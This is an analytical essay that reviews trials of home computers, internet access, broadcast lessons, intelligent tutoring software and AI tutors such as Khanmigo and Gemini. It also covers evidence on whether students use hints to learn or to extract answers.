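*Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement* (Fairlie and Robinson, 2013) reports a randomised trial in California with 1,123 students, mostly in grades 7 and 8, who had no computer at home. Half received one immediately and the rest at the end of the school year. By then, the first group was using computers for about 2.5 hours a week more than the second, including 0.8 hours more on schoolwork and 0.8 hours more on games. Grades, test scores, attendance, discipline and time spent on homework did not change.

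Fairlie and Robinson describe their estimates as precise enough to rule out even moderate effects in either direction. That seems right for grades, but the intervals for test scores extend further toward losses than gains. They run from a loss of 0.15 SD to a gain of 0.05 SD in English, and from a loss of 0.16 SD to a gain of 0.04 SD in maths. The trial therefore rules out all but a very small benefit to test scores, but not a modest loss. It also covered less than a year and did not include a test of general reasoning.

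These computers often had no internet connection, which might explain why they had so little effect. In a randomised trial in Lima, researchers tested this by giving laptops to 540 primary school children and home internet access to about 350 of them, chosen at random. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?* reports that those children became better at using computers and the internet, but that the connection had no significant effect on maths, reading, cognitive skills or self-esteem.

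### Three apparent exceptions

In *What past education technology failures can teach us about the future*, Reich says he knows of no school system that adopted a digital technology rapidly and saw durable benefits. He supports this with an international comparison, in which he sees no evidence that countries that put their classrooms online early have pulled ahead of the rest in growth, educational attainment or well-being. Three studies of national programs or broadcasts seem to be evidence against his view.

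In *Dynamic Impacts of School-Based Internet Access on Student Learning*, Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho (2023) examined how second-grade scores changed after public primary schools in Peru got an internet connection. The connections were not randomly assigned, so the researchers compared each school's results before and after it went online, drawing on the fact that schools connected in different years. Kho, Lakdawala and Nakasone's 2021 draft covers about 23,000 schools and 2.3 million children. In the first full year of access, maths scores were 0.028 standard deviations (SD) higher than they would have been without it, and reading scores were 0.018 SD higher. After five years, the gains were 0.111 SD in maths and 0.063 SD in reading.

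The exam is for second graders, so each year's scores belong to different children. The growth over five years was therefore in schools' ability to use the connection, not in any one child's advantage. By the fifth year, schools were 30% more likely to have a teacher with formal computer training, and the researchers think this explains part of the growth. They also checked that schools about to go online had not already been improving faster than others. This rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, though assigning access by lottery would have ruled out more.

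The OLPC schools showed no such growth over eight years. Internet access may explain the difference, since teachers can use the web to prepare lessons and an offline laptop helps less with that. But the schools differed too. The government's internet plan gave priority to larger schools with electricity and a secure computer room, while the laptop trial took place in small rural schools where one teacher often taught several grades in one room.

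Reich could reasonably count the Peruvian internet results as support for his claim that improvement takes educators years, since it took years in Peru. The results do count against the stronger belief that internet access never helps a school system.

China's satellite lessons are harder for him to explain. From 2004 the government equipped rural schools with satellite dishes, DVD players and computer rooms, and hired some of the country's most accomplished teachers to record lectures for them. The program reached 2,445 of 2,861 counties in four years. In *The Effect of Computer-Assisted Learning on Students' Long-Term Development*, Bianchi, Lu and Song (2022) compared people young enough to have had the lessons in middle school with people from the same county who were slightly too old. They used the staggered start dates to separate the program's effects from those of other changes over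 time.

In Bianchi, Lu and Song's 2020 draft, the younger group completed 0.85 more years of education. Seven to ten years after the lessons, they also scored 0.18 SD higher in maths and 0.23 SD higher in Chinese. On these figures, a national system adopted a technology quickly and saw lasting benefits. The draft also reports a 59% gain in earnings, which is a large effect to attribute to less than a year of extra schooling and test gains of about 0.2 SD. Without random assignment, it is hard to rule out other improvements that reached the same young people at the same time.

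Even if the estimates are accurate, they do not show that access alone works. The researchers attribute most of the effect to the recorded teachers and find little sign that computer classes or better-equipped local teachers contributed much. Only about 14% of teachers in rural secondary schools had a bachelor's degree in 2000, so the recordings often replaced a weaker lesson with a stronger one. Pupils watched them in class, where a local teacher kept them on task.

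*Sesame Street* fits the same pattern, although it was a broadcast for preschoolers and Reich's claim is about school systems and digital technology. When it started in 1969, only about two-thirds of Americans lived where they could receive it, largely because many stations carried it on UHF, a band that had weaker reception and that many sets could not pick up. In *Early Childhood Education by Television*, Kearney and Levine compared children in areas of good and poor reception and found that those who could watch did better in school, especially boys. In an interview in the American Economic Association's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019), Kearney put the drop in children falling behind their proper grade at 16%. The paper's estimates for adult education and earnings were too imprecise to show whether the benefit lasted.

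That study relied on where children happened to live, but an earlier one assigned access to the program at random. Kearney and Levine's 2016 draft, *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, describes how the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing company, first tried to compare children it had encouraged to watch with children it hadn't. The trial failed because so many of the children who weren't encouraged watched anyway. In the second year, ETS went to two cities where poor families mostly couldn't receive the program and gave a randomly chosen group of them cable television or a UHF converter. On a standard vocabulary test with an SD of 15 points, children in the chosen families gained 1.7 points while the others fell by 3.7, a difference of 5.4 points, or 0.36 SD.

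A few hundred children took part, and ETS also encouraged the families with the new equipment to watch, and that encouragement may itself have helped. The effect of 0.36 SD is still far larger than any the laptop trials found on school subjects. Most three- and four-year-olds did not go to preschool in 1970, and the most popular children's programs were cartoons. *Sesame Street* taught letters and numbers at an hour when many of these children would otherwise have had no teaching.

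Apart from the ETS trial, every randomised trial here found no gain in school subjects, and the other encouraging results come from non-randomised studies. The ETS trial counts against dismissing those gains as artefacts of weaker methods, at least for broadcasts. The randomised trials that found no gain also tested equipment or an internet connection, whereas China's programme and *Sesame Street* supplied lessons, so the results could differ because of the study method or because of what was tested. The safest reading is probably that access matters when it brings children better teaching than they would have had without it.

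### What carries over to AI

Reich expects AI's effect on schools to be "limited in either direction", according to the Ryan Institute on Complexity's summary. The laptop trials support him for a school that buys an AI tutor, hands out passwords and leaves its lessons unchanged. Peru's teachers had more preparation than many schools are likely to offer for AI, yet what happened in class barely changed. But the Chinese and *Sesame Street* results suggest that an AI tutor may have the best chance of helping children who would otherwise get poor teaching or none. Tutoring software offers better evidence than laptops do on whether an AI tutor can teach well enough to help them.

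The forecast is much less reliable for chatbots that students find by themselves. Laptops had little effect partly because students did little schoolwork on them. Reich and the journalist Jesse Dukes describe in the education magazine Kappan how ChatGPT arrived differently. It reached 100 million users in 60 days, and most American secondary students already had a device to use it on. An Oregon teacher noticed in 2023 that all her students had switched from Google to Bing, and eventually realized that they wanted its free built-in AI. In a New York district that was choosing an AI platform made for schools, five students on a panel all said they would use ChatGPT instead whenever they could.

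Chatbots can also complete a student's homework, which the computers in the California trial could not. Those computers gave students another place to work, and students spent about as long on homework as before. With a chatbot, a student could spend less time working through problems alone and still hand everything in. The home-computer trials could not have detected this harm because the computers could not cause it. Their null results are therefore no reason to think that chatbots are harmless, though they do weaken the general suspicion that any screen at home will damage a child's schoolwork.

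The studies in Peru and Romania come closest to measuring independent reasoning. Both used Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which children reason without help to complete visual patterns, and access to a computer did not reliably raise or lower their scores. But the test doesn't measure whether students can follow an argument or question a source, so a student could do well on it and still believe everything a chatbot tells her.

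A randomised trial of access to AI would answer the question more directly, but the comparison group can get AI anyway, the same problem that spoiled ETS's first attempt. Reich and Dukes point out that when a technology arrives without schools choosing it, researchers also can't be sure what the tool is, how people are meant to use it, or when a school started using it. ETS's solution could still work. Researchers would look for places where something prevents students from using AI, such as a poor connection or the price of a better model, and remove the obstacle for a random half. Where nearly everyone already has access, they could randomly assign some schools to block chatbots on school devices, although students could still use them on their phones, which would weaken the contrast.

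Such a trial would have to be large and long. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly 2 × (2.8 ÷ effect in SD)² students in each group. Detecting the first-year maths gain from Peru's school internet, 0.028 SD, would take about 20,000 students per group. Detecting the fifth-year gain, 0.111 SD, would take about 1,300. Assigning whole schools instead of individuals would raise both figures, because students in the same school tend to resemble one another. A one-year trial of ordinary size would probably have missed the internet's effect, and could also miss a slow gain or loss from AI.

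The study would need to test students in the first year and again several years later, both on solving unfamiliar problems without AI and on judging a mixture of correct and incorrect AI answers. If students with access did as well as the others on both tests, Reich's forecast would look right for chatbots as well as for laptops. If they did worse on the unassisted problems but their homework marks did not fall, that would be the first large-scale evidence for the substitution view from a study of access alone.

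## How much tutoring software taught, and what AI has added

Unlike a laptop, tutoring software tries to do some of the teaching. The tutoring view depends on the claims that this software raised learning and that AI supplies something it lacked. There is fairly good evidence that the software raised learning, though by less than enthusiasts tend to suggest. The evidence for the second claim is thin, largely because few trials have compared an AI tutor with good software that doesn't converse.

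### How the software handles one problem

*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) lists the parts that researchers long treated as defining an intelligent tutoring system. A model of the subject holds the rules an expert would use. A model of the student tracks what she knows. A teaching module picks the next hint or problem, and an interface lets her enter her working. Simpler programs, which Kulik and Fletcher call computer-assisted instruction, respond only after the student gives her final answer.

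The ticket problem shows why that difference matters. Suppose a student uses *a* for the number of adults and then, without noticing, for the number of children as well. She writes 9*a* + 5*a* = 840 and gets *a* = 60. This is right only because the school happened to sell equal numbers of adult and child tickets. A program that marks only final answers would give her full credit.

An intelligent tutoring system would check the equation first. Her line breaks the rules in its model of algebra, and it may also match a common mistake that the designers wrote in, such as using one letter for two different quantities. The program flags the line. If she asks for help, it gives hints that run from vague to specific. The first might be a question about what *a* stands for, and the next a reminder that everyone who isn't an adult is a child. The last gives her 120 − *a*.

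The program also updates its estimate of whether she can write one quantity in terms of another. The classic method of knowledge tracing does this with four numbers. Say there was a 40% chance that she already had the skill. Students who have it slip 10% of the time, students who lack it guess correctly 20% of the time, and each attempt gives a student who lacks it a 15% chance of learning it. She got the step wrong, so the chance that she had the skill falls to

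0.4 × 0.1 ÷ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.08.

Adding the chance that she has just learned it gives 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.15, or about 0.22. The program therefore sets another problem that needs the same skill, perhaps the one about blending two coffees. If she gets that step right without help, the estimate rises to 0.62. A second success raises it to 0.90 and a third to 0.98. A common threshold for mastery is 0.95, so she would move on after three correct answers. The program tracks her division separately and does not make her practise it if she can already do it.

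### From two standard deviations to a fifth of one

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that one-to-one human tutoring raised scores by 2 SD, from the 50th percentile to the 98th, and challenged researchers to find a cheaper method that worked as well. His figure is the most famous in this field, and Khan cited the study in his TED talk. According to Kulik and Fletcher, Bloom based the claim on two studies by his own graduate students, and neither tested tutoring by itself, because the tutored students also followed a mastery program with special materials and procedures. Students who followed the mastery program without tutors gained 1.2 SD, so the tutors added 0.8 SD.

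Other research on human tutoring found smaller effects. Kulik and Fletcher collected five reviews, with a median effect of 0.40 SD. Two SD was therefore never a sensible target for software, and a program that raised scores by 0.4 SD would be doing about as well as ordinary human tutoring.

By that standard, the headline result for tutoring software looks excellent. Kulik and Fletcher started with about 550 reports and kept the 50 that had a proper comparison with conventional teaching. Students who used the software did better in 46 of those 50. The median gain was 0.66 SD, enough to move an average student to the 75th percentile.

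However, the gain depended heavily on the test. It averaged 0.73 SD in the 38 studies that used locally written tests, often designed to match what the program taught, but 0.13 SD in the nine that used standardised tests, which moves an average student only to the 55th percentile.

The same learning can produce both figures. For example, a program might teach students to turn word problems into equations, and raise the share of such questions they answer correctly by 15 percentage points. If the evaluators write a test of 20 such questions, the average rises by 3 marks, which is an effect of 0.75 SD if the SD is 4 marks. If only four of the 40 questions on the state exam need the skill, the average there rises by 0.6 marks, which is 0.075 SD if the SD is 8 marks. The first effect is ten times as large because every question on the evaluators' test needs the skill the program taught, compared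 with a tenth of the questions on the state exam.

Students who used the program can also have an advantage on a matched test because its questions look familiar. If the questions share the program's wording and layout, part of that advantage has little to do with algebra. Kulik and Fletcher excluded studies whose tests reused practice questions, which removes the worst of this problem but not all of it.

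They also defend the local tests, which required students to solve problems, as the software had taught them to do. Many of the standardised tests were multiple-choice, which they say rewards recognising an answer. In an early study of one algebra program, students gained 0.99 SD on the problem-solving tests and 0.36 SD on the standardised ones. Studies that used standardised tests also tended to be larger and to involve younger students, but those differences can't explain a gap within a single study.

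The defence has some merit, since multiple-choice exams measure independent reasoning poorly. But the local tests, like ordinary school exams, mostly contain the kinds of problem that students had practised. The local results are good evidence that the software built the skills it targeted, while 0.13 SD is the better estimate of what a school system will see in its exam results.

Large American trials point the same way. In 2007 the US Department of Education published a study, requested by Congress, in which researchers randomly assigned teachers to use reading or maths software or to teach as before. On average, the two groups' test scores did not differ significantly. Kulik and Fletcher include a 2009 follow-up, which covered 775 students in the schools that tested Cognitive Tutor, the most widely used intelligent tutoring system. Students who used the program for about 36 hours scored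 0.06 SD lower than the comparison group, effectively no difference.

The best evidence comes from a trial of the same program in 147 schools across seven American states (Israni, Sales and Pane, *Mastery Learning in Practice*, 2018). Researchers from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, grouped similar schools, then randomly assigned some to Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a full course with textbooks as well as software. The others kept their usual algebra course. About 25,500 students took part over two years. The researchers and the company gave schools only the support that ordinary customers would get.

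The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale* reports that the course made no significant difference in the first year. In the second year, high school students who took it scored about 0.2 SD higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The estimate for middle schools was similar but too imprecise to rule out no effect. However, What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), a federal review, gives the high school trial its top rating for design but lists neither year's result as statistically significant.

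Different students took algebra each year, so the improvement must have come from the schools and not from students' longer exposure to the software. Teachers do not seem to have learned to use the software as its designers intended. In logs from 18 of the high schools, Israni and colleagues found that the median student's time on the software fell from 33 hours in the first year to 24 in the second. Teachers also became more likely to move students on before they had mastered a topic, which probably lowered scores.

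The teaching around the software may be what improved, since the course recommends three days of ordinary lessons for every two on the computer. Kulik and Fletcher describe a small study in which one teacher knew an earlier program well, and his students gained 0.96 SD. He walked around the room, helping those who were stuck and giving the others harder questions. Two teachers new to the program marked papers while their students worked, and those students ended up 0.23 SD behind. A sample of three teachers is too small to prove much, but the contrast is consistent with the larger trial.

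The evidence therefore supports a modest form of the tutoring view's first claim. Good software can raise scores on an outside test by perhaps 0.2 SD once schools have had time to get used to it. That is much less than Bloom's figure, but more than the laptop trials found.

### AI tutors compared with ordinary teaching

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student had one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in class, where students worked through problems together with instructors on hand. Half the students had the AI lesson first. On tests taken straight afterwards, the median gain was about twice as large with the AI tutor.

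The result is more impressive because active teaching is a demanding comparison. But the trial covered only two lessons and tested students immediately afterwards, with questions written for those lessons. Students could also take the AI lesson at their own pace, and the instructors had given the model worked solutions to draw on. Well-prepared material and self-pacing might have produced much of the gain even without any conversation with the AI. Other trials used less demanding comparisons. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025), a randomised experiment with 334 university students, compared those who had some access to an AI tutor with those who had only a textbook.

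*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) describes a longer trial in Sierra Leone, with 48 maths classes in 12 schools. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini in a tutoring mode for half of their maths lessons over eight weeks, while the others had their usual lessons. In the Gemini lessons, teachers set the goals and wrote opening questions, pairs of students worked with Gemini on a shared device, and the teacher then led a discussion. A separate organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

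Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 SD more than the others, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only 24 classes on each side (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49 SD). Stronger students gained more, as Reich expects. Based on the trial's figures, a student who began 1 SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD, while one who began 1 SD below would gain only about 0.06 SD.

Google was testing its own product, but registering the plan in advance and hiring an outside test-maker reduce some of the concern about bias. The researchers enrolled 1,763 students, but the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, lists only 1,423 with complete data. If weaker students were more likely to drop out of the Gemini classes, the gain would look too large.

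Even a perfectly accurate estimate would measure the combined effect of the AI and the other changes made alongside it. The classes with Gemini also had devices, pair work, and a new lesson structure that their teachers had to plan for. The comparison teachers received the same training but taught standard lessons. The trial is therefore good evidence that a teacher can build useful lessons around an AI tutor, but it provides only weak evidence about how much of the benefit came from the AI.

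A trial at the University of Maryland seems to show the opposite. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students in total, to teach for a semester either with an AI study assistant on their course websites or without one. Among sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant had final grades 0.37 SD lower, and their participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 SD lower. Liu, Sweet and colleagues' earlier draft, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports grades 0.29 SD lower across all the courses, a difference that did not meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

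The assistant is unlikely to have caused these losses, because few students used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and that about 40% of those did so only once. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, the loss per user would be 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 SD. That would drop an average student to roughly the 1st percentile, which is not believable for a chatbot that many users opened only once.

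Either the offer affected people who never used the assistant, or something else lowered the grades. Instructors might have run their courses differently once the assistant was available. Chance is at least as plausible, because the instructors set the grades, and a few strict markers among 15 could lower the average. Kulik and Fletcher excluded grades as an outcome in their review for a similar reason.

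The assistant also did little tutoring. Its default setting answered questions directly, and only two instructors ended the term with the tutoring mode switched on. Students sought information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of requests, and feedback on their own work in under 1%. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes the university's provost as saying, "We don't have clear findings from the study." That seems right. The trial shows how little students may use an assistant that an institution simply switches on, but it is weak evidence that AI tutoring lowers achievement.

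Liu also studied Goblins, an AI maths tutor that teachers assigned to middle school students in Arizona. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that students who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less. Students were not randomly assigned an amount of practice, so the difference may reflect keener students practising more. About half of the 6,000 students reached two problems a week. This take-up was far better than in Maryland, probably because teachers set the work.

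### Whether conversation adds to practice

To find out what AI adds, researchers have to give the comparison group the same practice without it. The same was true of earlier software. *Isolating the “Tech” from EdTech* (Ma, Fairlie and colleagues, 2020) tested a software program with more than 4,000 schoolchildren in rural China, some of whom did pencil-and-paper exercises instead. The program as a whole raised achievement, but the software generally added little or nothing to what paper exercises achieved, so most of the benefit seems to have come from doing more maths.

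A newer trial in rural China, reported in *Putting AI to the Test* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI improves such programs. It randomly assigned 8,647 primary school students to software that used AI to personalise the exercises, to similar software without personalisation, or to other educational activities. The AI version did not significantly raise achievement, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out more than a trivial gain. It may have worked less well than the ordinary software for students in the middle third of the ability range.

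The AI in that trial tailored practice to the student, so the result provides little evidence about conversational AI. It still counts somewhat against the tutoring view, because choosing the right problem for each student is half of what an intelligent tutoring system does, and in this very large trial it made no detectable difference.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on conversation. More than 6,000 middle school students in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, spent one class period on a maths program called NUMI. Everyone got videos, exercises, and a worked solution or guided help after a mistake. A random half had an AI tutor, which offered a hint about the first step and walked them through their mistakes. Separately, a random half of all students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.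 The students took a short test in class about a week later.

The AI tutor helped only when combined with the three-in-a-row rule. Among students under that rule, those with the AI tutor were about 3 percentage points more likely to correctly answer the test question on the first exercise they had practised, a marginally significant difference. The two groups did equally well on the matching question from a topic they had not practised. During the lesson, the AI group worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but needed fewer attempts to recover from a mistake.

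Even a trial of this size was too small to settle the matter. If about half of the students answer a question correctly, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a gain of 3 percentage points is 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting that reliably takes about 4,400 students per group, but dividing the sample by AI and by the rule left about 1,500 per group. With groups that small, a real 3-point effect would often produce a borderline result, but chance would occasionally produce one even if there were no effect.

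The rule by itself raised the share of students who got three in a row on the first exercise by 29 percentage points, but those students did no better a week later. This is a reason not to take mastery estimates at face value. Three correct answers were also enough for the student in the ticket example, after which the program would have estimated a 98% chance that she had the skill. That estimate applies to the end of practice and assumes that she won't forget.

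The Khanmigo trial is less encouraging for AI tutors. *One Click Away* reports gains similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI.

Students in a British trial benefited more from live chats than from prewritten hints, though a human tutor checked the AI's messages. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes the seven-week trial, which involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. Students who got a question wrong on Eedi, an online maths platform, received either a prewritten hint about their mistake or a live text chat. Some chats were with a human tutor. In the others, Google's LearnLM model drafted each message and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it.

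The most informative measure was whether students got the first question on the next topic right, before receiving any help with it. The share who did was 66% after a chat with LearnLM, 61% after a chat with a human tutor and 56% after a prewritten hint. The AI's lead over the human tutors could be luck, since the 95% interval runs from 1 point behind to 12 points ahead, but its lead over the prewritten hint is much less likely to be.

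That comparison still makes the AI look better than it should, for two reasons. The hint was a single message, whereas tutoring software can give a series of hints for each step. The human tutors also corrected some of the model's worst faults. They approved about three-quarters of its messages with little or no change, but when they intervened, it was most often to adjust the pace before a student lost patience with questions that an AI tutor working alone would have kept asking.

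Kulik and Fletcher found six reports on older programs that gave very fine-grained help, several of them by typed conversation. Most of the comparison students read a text covering the same material or watched recordings of other people's tutoring sessions, and none had ordinary lessons. The programs' average advantage over these students was 0.18 SD, while similar programs had an advantage of about 0.6 SD over conventional teaching. Much of the apparent benefit of conversation therefore probably came from good explanations. This may still be true of today's language models, although they converse far better than those programs did.

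On this evidence, conversation probably helps a little when a student has just made a mistake and has to fix it before moving on. None of these trials shows that conversation works better than the graded hints that tutoring software has offered for decades. NUMI's comparison group saw a full worked solution after each mistake, so those students had no chance to work out the next step themselves. The AI tutor might have helped only by breaking the solution into steps, which prewritten hints can also do.

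A better trial would use a single program, with the same exercises and the same amount of class time for everyone. After a mistake, some students would see a worked solution, some would get graded hints, and some would talk to an AI tutor. Comparing the AI tutor group with the graded hints group would show what conversation adds. A further group with ordinary lessons would show whether the program was worth using. Outsiders would write the test, students would take it without help some weeks later, and some problems would look nothing like those they had practised. The trial should run into a second year, because the gains from Cognitive Tutor appeared only then. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD would take at least 1,600 students in each group.

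If Burns is right that AI makes tutoring software cheaper to build for new subjects, an AI tutor that only matched the graded hints could still spread the same modest gains more widely. In that case, the old trials would be a good guide to how much students learn from it. If the AI group did better than the graded-hints group on the unfamiliar problems, the old trials would understate what AI tutors can do for independent reasoning.

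## Whether students use help to think or to avoid thinking

A tutor can affect a student's reasoning only through what she does with its help. Suppose she can't see how to write the number of children in the ticket problem, and the program hints that everyone who isn't an adult is a child. She can ignore the hint and keep guessing. She can use it to work out for herself that the number is 120 − *a*. Or she can click through to the last hint, copy 120 − *a* and go on to the next problem.

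The tutoring view depends on most students using hints to think, while the substitution view predicts that many will just try to get the answer. Judging by records of what students typed and clicked, they ask for no help more often than supporters of either view assume.

### Getting answers out of older software

Researchers first reported students gaming teaching software in 1973, when it ran on teletypes, according to Baker's retrospective, *Gaming the System*. One high school student called the behavior "sleazing". The term "gaming the system" came from a contest Baker held to name it.

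*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) describes 70 American students, aged about 12 to 14, who spent two lessons learning to draw scatterplots with a Cognitive Tutor. Observers discreetly watched each student for 20 seconds at a time. They recorded gaming when a student typed 1, 2, 3, 4 until something worked, or asked for hints too quickly to be thinking. Gaming took up about 3% of students' time, compared with 11% for chatting, and observers saw only 24% of students do it. But it was the only off-task behaviour clearly associated with lower scores on the test afterwards.

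Eight students gamed the system more than 10% of the time. All eight started out knowing almost nothing about scatterplots, so the fair comparison is with the 24 students who started equally low but never gamed. Those 24 averaged 68% on the final test, and the eight averaged 44%. Baker, Roll and colleagues later summarised the 2004 result in *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?*, writing that frequent gamers learned 38% less than students who never gamed, after adjusting for prior scores.

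The 38% is a correlation, and it is based on eight students. If gaming made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one between 68% and 44% about one time in ten. Students with the same prior score can also differ in other ways that affect how much they learn. When Baker and colleagues studied a further 102 students, those whose gaming was associated with poor learning tended to dislike computers and the tutor. Other students who gamed learned about as much as anyone else. The first kind of gaming tended to happen on the hardest steps, where students who extract the answers miss the practice they most need. This may explain how a habit that takes up so little time could affect learning.

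*In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*, by Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, describes a partial test of whether gaming the software causes poor learning. An on-screen character called Scooter looked angry when students gamed the software and gave them extra exercises. Observers saw 18% of students gaming with Scooter and 33% without it, but the two groups learned about the same amount. If gaming caused the whole learning loss, cutting it this much should have helped at least a little. Koedinger and colleagues suggest that gaming may not directly cause poor learning, or that students who stopped gaming found another way to avoid the work. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, since only a minority gamed in the first place.

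Vincent Aleven and Ken Koedinger analysed logs from a geometry version of Cognitive Tutor. When students asked for a hint, they went on to the last one, which all but gives the answer, 82% of the time. LearnLab's *Help abuse* describes students clicking too fast to have read the earlier hints, and puts such misuse at 36% of students' actions in one geometry unit, or 14% if a burst of clicks counts as a single action. Yet students also avoided help when they seemed to need it. After several mistakes on a step, they were more likely to try again than to ask for a hint.

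A log of clicks doesn't show what a student does once she has the answer. Some students seem to click through to the last hint and then work out why the answer is right, which turns the problem into a worked example. In one set of logs, students who spent longer looking at the last hint learned more. Someone who reads 120 − *a* and asks herself where the 120 came from may learn as much as someone who found the answer after the first hint.

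### How much a tutor should tell

A hint can help a student who is stuck, or it can give away the step she needed to practise. Researchers use the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of deciding how much help to give. If the tutor gives the expression 120 − *a* straight away, a student who has never seen one like it gets an example to learn from, but a student who was about to find it loses the chance to do so herself. If the tutor holds back, the second student benefits, but the first may spend ten minutes guessing. Nobody has a general rule for how much to tell, partly because it depends on what the student already knows, which changes as she learns. Guardrails that always withhold the answer settle the dilemma the same way for every student, including those who need an example.

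Changing what the student has to do, as well as how much the tutor tells her, can ease the problem. In an experiment that Koedinger and colleagues report, one group of geometry students had to name the theorem behind each step they solved, and the software checked their answer. The other group just solved problems. Both groups spent the same amount of time, so the students who gave reasons practised only half as many solution steps, but they solved problems as well as the others on the final test. They were also better at giving reasons and at recognising when a problem didn't contain enough information to solve it. Neither group had practised that last skill, so the gain is some evidence of better independent reasoning, at least within geometry.

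Feedback from the software seems to matter. When another version asked students to type explanations in their own words but gave no feedback, students largely ignored the request. When it gave feedback, they learned to write better explanations. Language models are much better suited to giving such feedback than older programs were, and this is probably the best argument from the earlier research for having an AI tutor ask students for explanations.

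### Coaching students to ask for help

Aleven, Koedinger and two colleagues tried to teach good use of help directly. Their Help Tutor ran alongside the geometry software and checked whether each student followed rules such as spending enough time on a hint to read it and asking for help after a mistake she didn't know how to fix. When a student broke a rule, she might get a message to slow down, or to try a hint because the step looked difficult for her.

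In two classroom experiments, students followed the rules more often while the messages were on, though only for some kinds of action. They also became better at describing what a student in an imaginary situation should do. But they didn't use the hints in a paper test any better, and they learned no more geometry than students with the ordinary software.

The researchers first suspected that students were merely obeying the messages, because they behaved no better on their first attempt at a step, before any message could appear. However, *Help Helps, but only so Much*, a later review by Aleven, Roll and colleagues (2016), reports that students kept using hints more deliberately for at least a while after the messages stopped. This still didn't lead to better learning.

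The lack of a geometry gain is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues, 2011) reports that the first study had 58 students. According to the sample-size formula given earlier for trials of AI access, a study with 29 students in each group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 SD or larger. Adjusting for earlier scores would make smaller effects detectable, but probably not a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 SD.

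More worryingly, students knew what they should do but often didn't do it. In interviews, many agreed with the messages but disliked getting them. The software also gave students a reason to guess. Its estimate of a student's skill used only her first action on each step, and it penalised asking for a hint as much as getting the step wrong. A wrong guess was therefore no worse for her score than a hint request, and a guess might be right. Advice to ask for help is unlikely to achieve much if the program's scoring favours guessing.

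### Two years with Khanmigo

The largest trial of an AI tutor in ordinary schools took place in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. *One Click Away*, by Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low, covers 18 middle schools where students who were behind in maths already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school. In those grades, students spent the sessions practising on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which gave hints and questions but not answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included at least some maths software without a conversational tutor.

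This design avoided the problem of students never logging on by making practice part of the school day. Students in the chosen grades averaged about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, and those still attending the remedial sessions in the second year averaged 45.

Students in the Khanmigo grades gained more in maths, by about 0.06 SD a year over the two years and 0.08 SD in the second year alone. The second figure is statistically significant by the usual standard, which the first narrowly misses. The first year's effect was close to zero, though the difference between the years could be chance. Students left the sessions once their scores improved enough, but the researchers kept them in the comparison because dropping them would have removed the program's successes. They estimate that a student who attended throughout the second year gained about 0.14 SD.

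The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so it can't directly measure what the AI added. The researchers compared the gain per hour of practice with earlier estimates from schools that used Khan Academy alone. Students in the trial gained 0.007 SD per hour, while the earlier estimates were 0.005 SD on average and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used their time best. Practice could therefore account for the whole gain, although a small contribution from the AI would also fit these numbers. Khan Academy also uses the trial's maths test to choose each student's exercises, so the results might overstate the program's benefit. The researchers plan to add results from the state exam, which has no such link.

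The AI may have added so little because students did not use it much. In the second year's message logs, 96% of the 563 students messaged Khanmigo at least once. But the median student did so on only a third of the days she practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful.

The researchers sorted the messages by what students wrote or clicked:

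| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as a request for help | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

In one of the messages with reasoning, a student explained that an angle had to be 60 degrees because the other options were all bigger than a right angle. By contrast, a student who had already got a question wrong wanted Khanmigo to give the answer because they saw no point in doing the question again.

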